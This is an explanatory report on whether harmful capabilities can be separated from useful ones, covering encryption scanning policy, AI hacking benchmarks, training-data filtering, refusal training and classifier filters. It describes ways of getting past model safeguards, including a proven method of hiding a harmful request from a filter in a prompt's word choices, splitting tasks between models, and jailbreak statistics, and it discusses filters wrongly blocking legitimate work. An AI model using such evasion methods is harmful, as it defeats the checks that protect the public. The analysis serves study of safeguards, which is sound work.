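How often scanning flags innocent people depends heavily on what it looks for. Suppose a service's users send ten billion photos a day. If software that compares them with a list of known abuse images wrongly matches one in a million, it flags 10,000 innocent photos a day. Requiring 30 matches per account removes nearly all of these, provided the errors are independent. But software that looks for new abuse images, or for adults grooming children, has no such list and has to interpret pictures or conversations. At an error rate of one in a thousand, it would flag ten million innocent items a day. A threshold also helps less, because a parent with one innocent photo of a child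 in the bath may well have thirty.

Matching against a fixed list of known images therefore comes closer than the other schemes to separating harm from benefit. Most users would lose little, as long as the list contained only what it was supposed to. The main disagreement is about whether the list would stay that way once every phone had the software. The experts' doubts seem justified, since a government could secretly demand an addition.

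### The British order to Apple

The British government has shown that it will make secret demands about encryption. In February 2025 Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from the UK. This optional feature keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even with a warrant. Newspapers reported that the government had sent Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. For almost two years officials would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed.

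On 19 November 2026, three Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple such a notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would harm national security. The judges answered that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, 2026). The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal hasn't yet decided whether the notice is lawful. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027, and the government reportedly withdrew one notice and issued another, believed to cover only the UK.

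*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a statement of the government's case. A judge can authorise the police to search a criminal's home, car or parcels, and the government sees no reason to treat online data differently. Apple has helped investigators for years, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. A warrant to search one house doesn't require builders to keep a key to all the others, which weakens the government's comparison.

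So far the order seems to have removed a protection without giving the police a separate way past it. New users in Britain can't turn the feature on, and existing users will eventually have to turn it off, though Apple had set no deadline by late November. People elsewhere can still use it. The feature was optional, so probably only a minority of British users had turned it on, which limits both what the public lost and what the police gained.

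Martin also recalls a 2018 essay by technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, who expected that criminals wouldn't simply change services once they knew about an access scheme. The officials may be right about many criminals. The British case could eventually provide some evidence, but the government hasn't published figures on what the notice has achieved.

### The European proposals

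The European Union has spent more than four years on a law against child sexual abuse material that its critics call Chat Control. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have allowed orders to scan encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments, negotiating as the Council, dropped compulsory scanning from their position, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. The remaining dispute is mostly over voluntary scanning, in which a company chooses to search its users' messages. A temporary regulation permits this until 3 April 2028 but expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications.

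The European Parliament wants to limit searches to specific suspects and known images, and to have a judge approve each search, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming among all their users.

By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well. That agreement now looks less secure. A document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, had proposed removing the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow companies to scan messages on the device (Reuter 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).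 Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December, and the temporary rules continue if it fails.

The Commission is pursuing lawful access separately. In its June 2025 roadmap, it promised a technical plan on encryption for 2026 and new decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. Europol and the Joint Research Centre's *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement* (September 2026) assessed what technologies such as encrypted computing could mean for the police. None of this yet obliges a company to provide access.

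### What police can do without changing the cipher

Police can investigate a great deal without any of these schemes. Phone companies and many online services have records of who contacted whom, when, and often from where, and a court can order them to hand those records over. How much they hold depends on the service. When a US grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. Many people also back up their messages to a cloud service that holds the keys, which is why Advanced Data Protection matters so much to the British police.

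Officers can also seize a phone and break into it. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock the iPhone of a gunman who had killed people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI dropped the case after a contractor found another way in, reportedly for about $900,000. Methods like this become cheaper once a company sells them to many police forces, but officers still need physical access to the phone.

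Police can hack phones remotely and reach many suspects at once. In 2020 French police installed software on the phones of EncroChat, an encrypted messaging service popular with drug gangs, and read messages on the devices. Europol said in 2023 that the operation had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide. The FBI went further and secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, ANOM, whose customers were mostly criminals. Police used it to make more than 800 arrests in 2021. Both operations left the encryption on everyone else's phones intact, but they put a whole service's users under surveillance, including any who had committed no crime. Defendants in several countries have challenged the EncroChat evidence.

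Hacking gives the police a reason to leave flaws unrepaired. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years, and told Microsoft in early 2017 only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. In May, criminals used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a repair two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Governments can reduce this risk by reporting flaws sooner. The US has a formal process for deciding when to report them, but it still lets agencies keep some secret.

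## Where useful and harmful AI skills overlap

A cipher does the same thing to every message, so it has no harmful part for an engineer to remove. An AI model has thousands of skills, such as translating Portuguese, explaining a tax form and planning how to break into a company's network, and it learned these largely from different material. It also has to process requests in plaintext, so the proof that nobody can pick out criminal messages from ciphertext doesn't apply to a model, its filters or the company that hosts it.

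The mathematics that rules out separation for ciphers therefore leaves it open for models. How much is possible depends on how far the useful and harmful skills overlap. Suppose a harmful task requires a set of skills *S*ₕ, and all the useful tasks together require a set *S*ᵤ. Legitimate users lose nothing if a developer removes only skills in

*S*ₕ \ *S*ᵤ

which are the ones that the harmful task needs and no useful task does. The developer needn't remove all of them, because a task fails if one essential skill is missing. Developers who filter biology texts out of their training data are counting on this. Real skills don't have such sharp edges, though, and nobody can list the ones inside a model. There are also several arguments that the set is often empty, or that emptying it achieves little.

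### Arguments that the harm can't be taken out

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that whether an output does harm often depends on context the model doesn't have. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. A good phishing email may read exactly like a good marketing email. The malicious part is the link or attachment, which the model doesn't need to be given, so any model that can write marketing emails can also write phishing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences where the harm would occur, such as in email services that scan links.

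The argument holds for phishing, and for many requests in computer security, where the model is given some code but not told who owns it. It is less convincing for requests that are dangerous in almost any context. So few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a virus more contagious that refusing them, or checking who they are, might do little harm. Models also have more context than they did in 2024. An agent that works for hours inside a company's files has a fair amount of evidence about what its user is doing, though a careful criminal can fake some of it.

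Criminals can also split a harmful task into parts that look innocent. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this with pairs of models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). Each pair had a strong model that refused harmful requests and a weak model that would attempt them but did them badly. The strong model did the difficult steps, which were harmless on their own, and the weak one did the rest. One pair succeeded 43% of the time at writing code with a deliberate security flaw, while neither model succeeded more than 3% of the time alone.

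Help from a second model counts as an attack under the definition of separability, but testers who examine one model at a time will miss it. Splitting a job between models works best when the hard part is innocent and the harmful part is easy. If the hard part is suspicious, a criminal still needs a strong model that won't refuse to do it.

A capable model may also infer facts that its training data never states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and one identified only by a number. The model could then name the hidden city as Paris, although no fine-tuning document had done so. Deleting every sentence that named the city would not have kept the fact out of the model. The effect was unreliable, especially in smaller models, but models have become much better at reasoning since then.

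A model can learn some facts only from experiment, such as which of ten laboratory procedures keeps a particular kind of cell alive. In hacking, however, experiments are quick. An agent can run a piece of code, see it fail, change a line and run it again within seconds. Gaps in a model's knowledge will therefore probably protect less against hacking than against biological weapons.

### A proof about filters

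*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), a paper by cryptographers, proves that for some models no fast filter can catch the harmful requests. Co-author Shafi Goldwasser also co-wrote the 1982 paper behind the modern definition of a secure cipher, and the two papers' results are similar.

Suppose a filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and innocent users write theirs by some process *G*, with plenty of variety. The theorem is that there is a model *M*′ and an adversary's process *G*′, about as fast as *G*, whose requests make *M*′ produce harmful output. Yet for any filter *F* that runs much faster than *M*′,

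| Pr(*F* blocks a request from *G*′) − Pr(*F* blocks a request from *G*) |

is negligible. A filter that lets nearly all the innocent requests through must also let nearly all the harmful ones through.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but takes a fixed amount of computing to solve. The adversary multiplies two large primes to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is

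*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*

Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in all, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the previous result. The adversary knows the primes and can take a shortcut. They encrypt a harmful request with the solution as the key, and hide the ciphertext in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. Wherever several words would fit naturally, they use the next few bits of ciphertext to choose one. Since ciphertext looks random, the choices look like ordinary variation. *M*′ has time to do the squarings, so it recovers the hidden request and obeys it, but the filter doesn't have time and can't tell the prompt from a normal one.

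The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which many cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter has much less computing power than the model and has no access to the model's weights. Both conditions on the filter are realistic for a company that wants filters that need little computing power, or for an outsider who wants to filter somebody else's model.

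The main limitation is that *M*′ is a special model, built to detect hidden messages and follow them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They mention a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network that looked artificial until thieves used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. That is a reason to be careful, but they have proved only that no fast filter works for every possible model. A filter could still work well for a particular model whose developer isn't trying to defeat it.

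The theorem also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, a filter that reads the model's internal workings, or a check on who the user is. If the developer has removed the harmful skill from the model, a hidden request for it will fail.

A second theorem shows that a filter on the model's answers can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on the solution to a puzzle that the filter can't solve. The closest real case would be advice whose harm nobody can recognise until someone follows it, such as a business plan that excludes certain customers without saying so. This seems less of a problem for weapons and hacking, where an expert can usually recognise a dangerous answer.

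### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

Hacking is a useful test of how far useful and harmful skills overlap, because researchers can measure its stages separately. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the owner doesn't allow. Finding a flaw might mean noticing a line of code that could corrupt the computer's memory. A crude input that triggers the flaw will only crash the program, but a precise one may let the attacker run any code they like, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution.

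An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit for it, while a defender mostly needs to find the flaw in order to repair it. If one of the two skills has to be removed from a model, it should therefore be exploit-building. China's government seems to have made a similar distinction in draft export rules in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the rules would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software, but only restrict exports of tools that look for flaws.

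Exploits have defensive uses too. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark (standard test) with 898 real flaws, describes exploitation as "inherently dual-use". A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves time for people with hundreds of reports to check. Epoch AI says this is partly why Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered to selected organisations in April 2026, raised few false alarms. Two security companies also found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first.

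Attackers often don't have to find new flaws. Most attacks use known flaws that somebody hasn't repaired yet, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out, and a published repair can show an attacker where to look. Axios reports tests in which Mythos crashed the system with 18 of 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Taking control was much harder than causing a crash, but Mythos built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in 5.7 hours. It also built eight working exploits from 18 security repairs to the Firefox browser.

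Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Epoch was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing, the programme that gave organisations access to the model, came with up to $100 million of free use, so the reports may have risen because organisations searched harder. The maintainers of curl, which is very heavily checked software, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

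The think tank IAPS reads the evidence differently. Its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites assessments that the model's most significant advance was in discovering unknown flaws. The disagreement is hard to settle because in June 2026 no public benchmark for finding flaws was difficult enough to tell the best models apart.

Models were already good at finding software flaws before Mythos Preview, so withholding that skill would now set defenders back a lot while hindering attackers only slightly. Models still differed widely in their ability to build exploits, so a developer had more to gain by withholding that ability.

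### Anthropic's attempts to hold back hacking skill

While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking skill, meaning to lower it more than other skills, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Opus 4.7 was less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also the weaker model generally, so the comparison doesn't show whether the experiment worked.

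Quartz (2026) reports that in a test based on widely used open-source programs, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) found flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for the more powerful Mythos 5. But Opus 5 built only 4 working exploits, while Mythos 5 built 13. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the company didn't specifically train it for cyber tasks, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presented the model's weakness at exploits as deliberate.

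On many general tests, Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 or better. The two models also found flaws equally well, but they differed by a factor of three in exploiting them. This is fairly good evidence that building exploits takes more than general ability. Comparing Opus 5 with a version of itself that had received the cyber training would give stronger evidence, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 probably differ in other ways as well.

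Anthropic also wrote its filters around the stages of an attack. Opus 5 lets anyone search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The filters block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies distribute software, because attackers are more likely to need it. They also block requests to build exploits. Defenders usually have their own source code, so treating source code and compiled programs differently seems sensible, although security staff who check other companies' products will lose some of the model's help.

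The main reason for doubt is that Opus 5 was still better at hacking than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvement. If that is correct, withholding the special training delays the skill by a number of model generations that the developer can't choose.

### Kimi K3, strong in general and weak at exploits

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's hacking skills and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model starts with a description of each flaw and tries to achieve up to 16 ranked capabilities, the highest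 of which is arbitrary code execution. Its score is the share of the 16 that it achieves, averaged across the flaws.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of 41 flaws, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the top result on any flaw, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, though it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The gap reflects skill rather than willingness, because K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying any of these tasks and the testers had turned off the US models' safeguards.

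Yet K3 did well on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may explain the difference. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about exploits. If so, K3 was an accidental and fairly successful test of limiting a model's hacking skills by filtering its training data. This explanation is conjecture, and it depends on the adviser's accusation being true.

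The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and came to a different view. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model did well on short technical tasks, including some that involved attacking browsers and corrupting memory, but worse on long ones. Irregular concluded that K3 trailed the best models more because it was less reliable through long operations than because it lacked basic security knowledge.

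Reliability matters so much because errors compound. If an exploit takes 20 steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*²⁰. At *p* = 0.95 that is 36%, and at *p* = 0.99 it is 82%. A model could therefore become more than twice as likely to complete the exploit without learning anything new about hacking. Users want a model that makes fewer mistakes over a long job, so a developer could hardly withhold that improvement. Useful and harmful skills therefore overlap much more than a list of topics would suggest.

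### Kimi K3.1 Pro, with and without security data

K3's weakness at exploits lasted about three months. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more post-training. Most of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

During this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks. For the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared this version with one trained with both included, using an internal test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source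 code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The table below shows the scores from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test contained 21.

| Model | Score | Solved, if 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
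| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 19 |

Without the removal, the extra training raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The simplest reading is that most of the gain came from improvements ordinary programmers also want, such as better coding, debugging and persistence, and that useful and harmful skills overlap heavily.

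The one-sixth figure is only a rough guide. Scores near 100% have little room to rise, and the same result is also a doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot may also have missed some security material. Most importantly, K3.1 Pro started as K3, so it already had whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The comparison therefore measures the effect of filtering late in training, and filtering from the beginning might have a larger effect.

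If general coding skill explains the leap in exploits, one might also have expected a larger rise on Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs, where the score went only from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. Perhaps a small gain in reliability produced a large gain in exploits because a single mistake can make an exploit fail. Some of the leap may instead have come from security material that the filter missed.

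Nobody outside the company can check, because Moonshot hasn't published the test. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If there were 21, the measured effect of the filtering is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. The test also seems easier than ExploitBench. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 flaws in Chrome, so a score of 81% on Moonshot's test doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro could exploit most flaws in a modern browser.

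Moonshot wants to avoid publishing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne quotes it, and says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been available for at least three months. It doesn't claim that the model is harmless. The table gives Moonshot's position some support. On this test, the filtered K3.1 Pro scores no higher than DeepSeek's model, which people can already download, while the unfiltered version scores about five points higher. If τ, the tolerable level of harm, is the harm people can already do with existing tools, only the filtered version passes.

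But that limit rises with every stronger model that anyone releases, which is the problem Bengio and colleagues pointed out.

It is also unclear how much useful ability the removal took away. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting them inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, and those defenders lost the same 9.5 points as the attackers. Ordinary programmers seem to have lost little. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, nearly level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in general ability. Measuring the loss properly would also require the unfiltered version's coding scores.

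### Independent tests of K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, and AISI published its own results in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes trials on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which was among the best closed models in June.

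Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that, on a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in none. A successful run cost about $42. Neither model got through the hardest network, which had no known weaknesses, although GPT-6 Astra models did so in every run they completed. K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks.

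These trials included too few attempts, 10 to 12 per network, to detect modest differences between the two models. Nobody was defending the networks, and a real company's staff might have noticed the intruder. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that removing security data would keep an open model well behind. Moonshot's filtered model reached the closed frontier of June 2026 about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI had estimated in July for open models.

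AISI's result is consistent with Moonshot's account, since K3.1 Pro remained behind the best closed models, but it doesn't confirm the 9.5 points. AISI didn't test exploit-building, and breaking into a network also takes other skills, such as moving from one machine to the next. An outside tester could now run the published model on ExploitBench and compare it with K3's 32%. To measure what the filtering did, AISI would need the unfiltered version, which only Moonshot can supply.

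## Refusal training and filters: separating by request

Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can instead leave the skill in the model and decide, for each request, whether to allow its use.

### Training a model to decline

Refusal training is part of post-training. The developer collects requests and pairs each with a suitable reply, such as an explanation for someone who asks how vaccines work and a polite refusal for someone who asks how to spread a disease. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make those replies more likely. In its simplest form, the training lowers the average of

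−log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

where P is the probability that the model gives that reply to that request. The second term is there because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything. Developers usually add a round of rewards, in which the model answers new requests and training strengthens its refusals of the harmful ones and its helpful answers to the rest.

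Neither step removes information about diseases from the model's weights, so fine-tuning can make it accessible again once the weights are public. Sometimes an unusual prompt is enough to get round the safeguards, and such a prompt is called a jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model without filters refused only 14% of the jailbreaks it was tested on.

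Models do much better when nobody is trying to trick them. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 without filters on requests in seven languages. The model avoided helping with 96.34% of the harmful requests and refused only 0.09% of the harmless requests that touched on sensitive subjects. With the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its website, it avoided helping with 98.54% of the harmful requests and refused 0.47% of the harmless ones. The instructions cut the failures by more than half but made wrongful refusals about five times as common. The requests covered 16 subjects, including eating disorders and illegal drugs, so these averages are weak evidence about weapons in particular.

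### Filters around the model

Developers of the most capable models also use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that sort text into categories. An input classifier checks the user's prompt and an output classifier checks the model's answer. To train theirs, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution" listing permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of examples of each, and software translated and reworded them for variety. The output classifier updates its score with every word of the answer, so it can stop the model mid-sentence.

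A filter can also pass a suspicious request to a weaker model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that its filters flagged as related to hacking, biology or chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A student whose innocent question is flagged by mistake still gets a good answer, and an attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 would have given them anyway.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the filters lifted for selected users. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. Fable 5 has the same skill in its weights, but because of its filters it made no progress on hacking tests in which nobody tried to evade them.

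### Why filters make mistakes

A classifier gives each request a score, and the filter blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold blocks more of both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the requests that the company knowingly blocks even though they are probably harmless. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

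Better training can shrink the overlap but can't remove it, because a harmful request and a harmless one may have identical wording. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. If a hundred people ask the same question about venom and one of them plans to poison someone, a filter that checks only the question has to block all of them or none.

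The same problem arises with hacking requests, which Anthropic sorts into four classes, from prohibited to benign. One of the middle classes, high-risk dual use, includes building exploits and breaking into networks, which security professionals do every day with the owner's permission. Fable 5's filters block these requests because the text doesn't show whether the user has permission.

The number of mistakes also depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives ten million requests, one thousand of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. These illustrative numbers give the following results.

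| | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | 950 | 50 |
| 9,999,000 legitimate requests | 49,995 | 9,949,005 |

Fifty harmful requests get through, and the filter stops almost 50,000 legitimate ones. Only about one blocked request in 54 is harmful, although the filter is right 99.5% of the time. If π is the share of all requests that are harmful (the base rate), *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, then the share of blocked requests that are harmful is

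π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*f*)

When π is one in 10,000, even a small *f* can mean that most blocked requests are legitimate. A filter with an *f* of 0.05% would wrongly block about 5,000 requests, and five out of six blocked requests would still be legitimate. A provider that closed the account of everyone it blocked would therefore mostly punish innocent people.

An attacker can reword a request and try again, so the 95% is less reassuring than it looks. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give the attacker a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider may notice 14 blocked requests in a row.

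Making a weapon requires answers to many questions. If someone needed ten answers and each had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that all ten would get through on the first attempt would be about one in ten trillion. Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, because finding one can be enough to get all the answers.

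### Results for Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, tested two versions of their system. They invited 405 people to attack the first and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours by the researchers' estimate, but nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

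That version refused ordinary requests much more often than later versions did. The second version was more practical. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of jailbreaks, compared with 14% without filters. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. These figures describe a different system from the one that withstood 3,000 hours of attack.

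*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's earlier filters. The old output classifier judged the answer without seeing the question, and some answers look harmless out of context. The new design checks the two together. This change increased the computation needed to run the filters by about 50%, so the researchers split the work into two stages. First, a probe performs a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it works, which adds almost no computation. Only exchanges that the probe flags go on to a second, more careful check.

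In a trial on real traffic, the finished system flagged 0.05% of requests, about an eighth of the earlier rate. It needed 40 times less computing than the researchers' single-stage version, which is roughly 27 times less than the older pair of filters. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

The new design costs much less, but the evidence that it is harder to beat is weaker. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old filters in 695,000 attempts, and two in the single-stage version in 226,000. At the old rate, about four would be expected, so the difference could easily be chance. No paid attacker found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort.

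### Blocked calls on a coding benchmark

In Anthropic's early data, Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of all sessions. Most people don't ask a chatbot about software flaws or proteins, though, and users who do could lose the stronger model's help far more often.

FrontierBench is a set of 74 hard computing tasks, many from science and engineering fields such as computational biology and physics simulation. In July 2026 Anthropic ran it with the filters on and published the results in Opus 5's system card. Opus 5's filters flagged 5% of calls to the model, in 4% of attempts, while Fable 5's flagged 42% of calls, in 26% of attempts. The flagged calls went to Opus 4.8. The tasks were legitimate, so presumably nearly all the flags were either errors or part of the safety margin.

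Fable 5 scored 33.7%, Opus 5 scored 44.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7%. If Fable 5 did only as well as Opus 4.8 on the attempts with flagged calls, it would have scored about 39% without its filters. The filters would then account for half the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. This estimate is rough because the flagged tasks may have been unusually hard and Fable 5 probably did part of the work on them.

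Much of the difference in flags was deliberate. Opus 5 is weaker than Fable 5 at building exploits, so Anthropic gave it narrower filters. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*). Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, because it preferred to release the model early and refine the filter later.

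Some users lost nearly all of Fable 5's improvements over its predecessor. At launch, a biologist was in effect using Opus 4.8. A chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled version. The filters probably misclassified this as an attacker's work. Independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because they couldn't easily tell which of the two models had answered.

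The 42% is probably out of date. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, retrained it, and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Fable 5.1, released in September, produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though Anthropic says its filters are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Developers can clearly get filters to catch fewer harmless requests within months. Professional biologists have gained the least, because their questions most resemble the dangerous ones.

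### The effort needed to get past filters

Determined users still get past such filters. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's testers needed about six hours in spring 2026 to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. An amateur would probably need much longer than these professionals, unless someone had published a jailbreak that still worked.

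The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours, though every system tested remained vulnerable.

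These gains are uneven, because companies concentrate on the subjects that worry them most. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's testing team, describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to bypass for biological weapons but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The speaker credits the improvement to companies' effort and investment rather than to more capable models.

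A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks on the older filters. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

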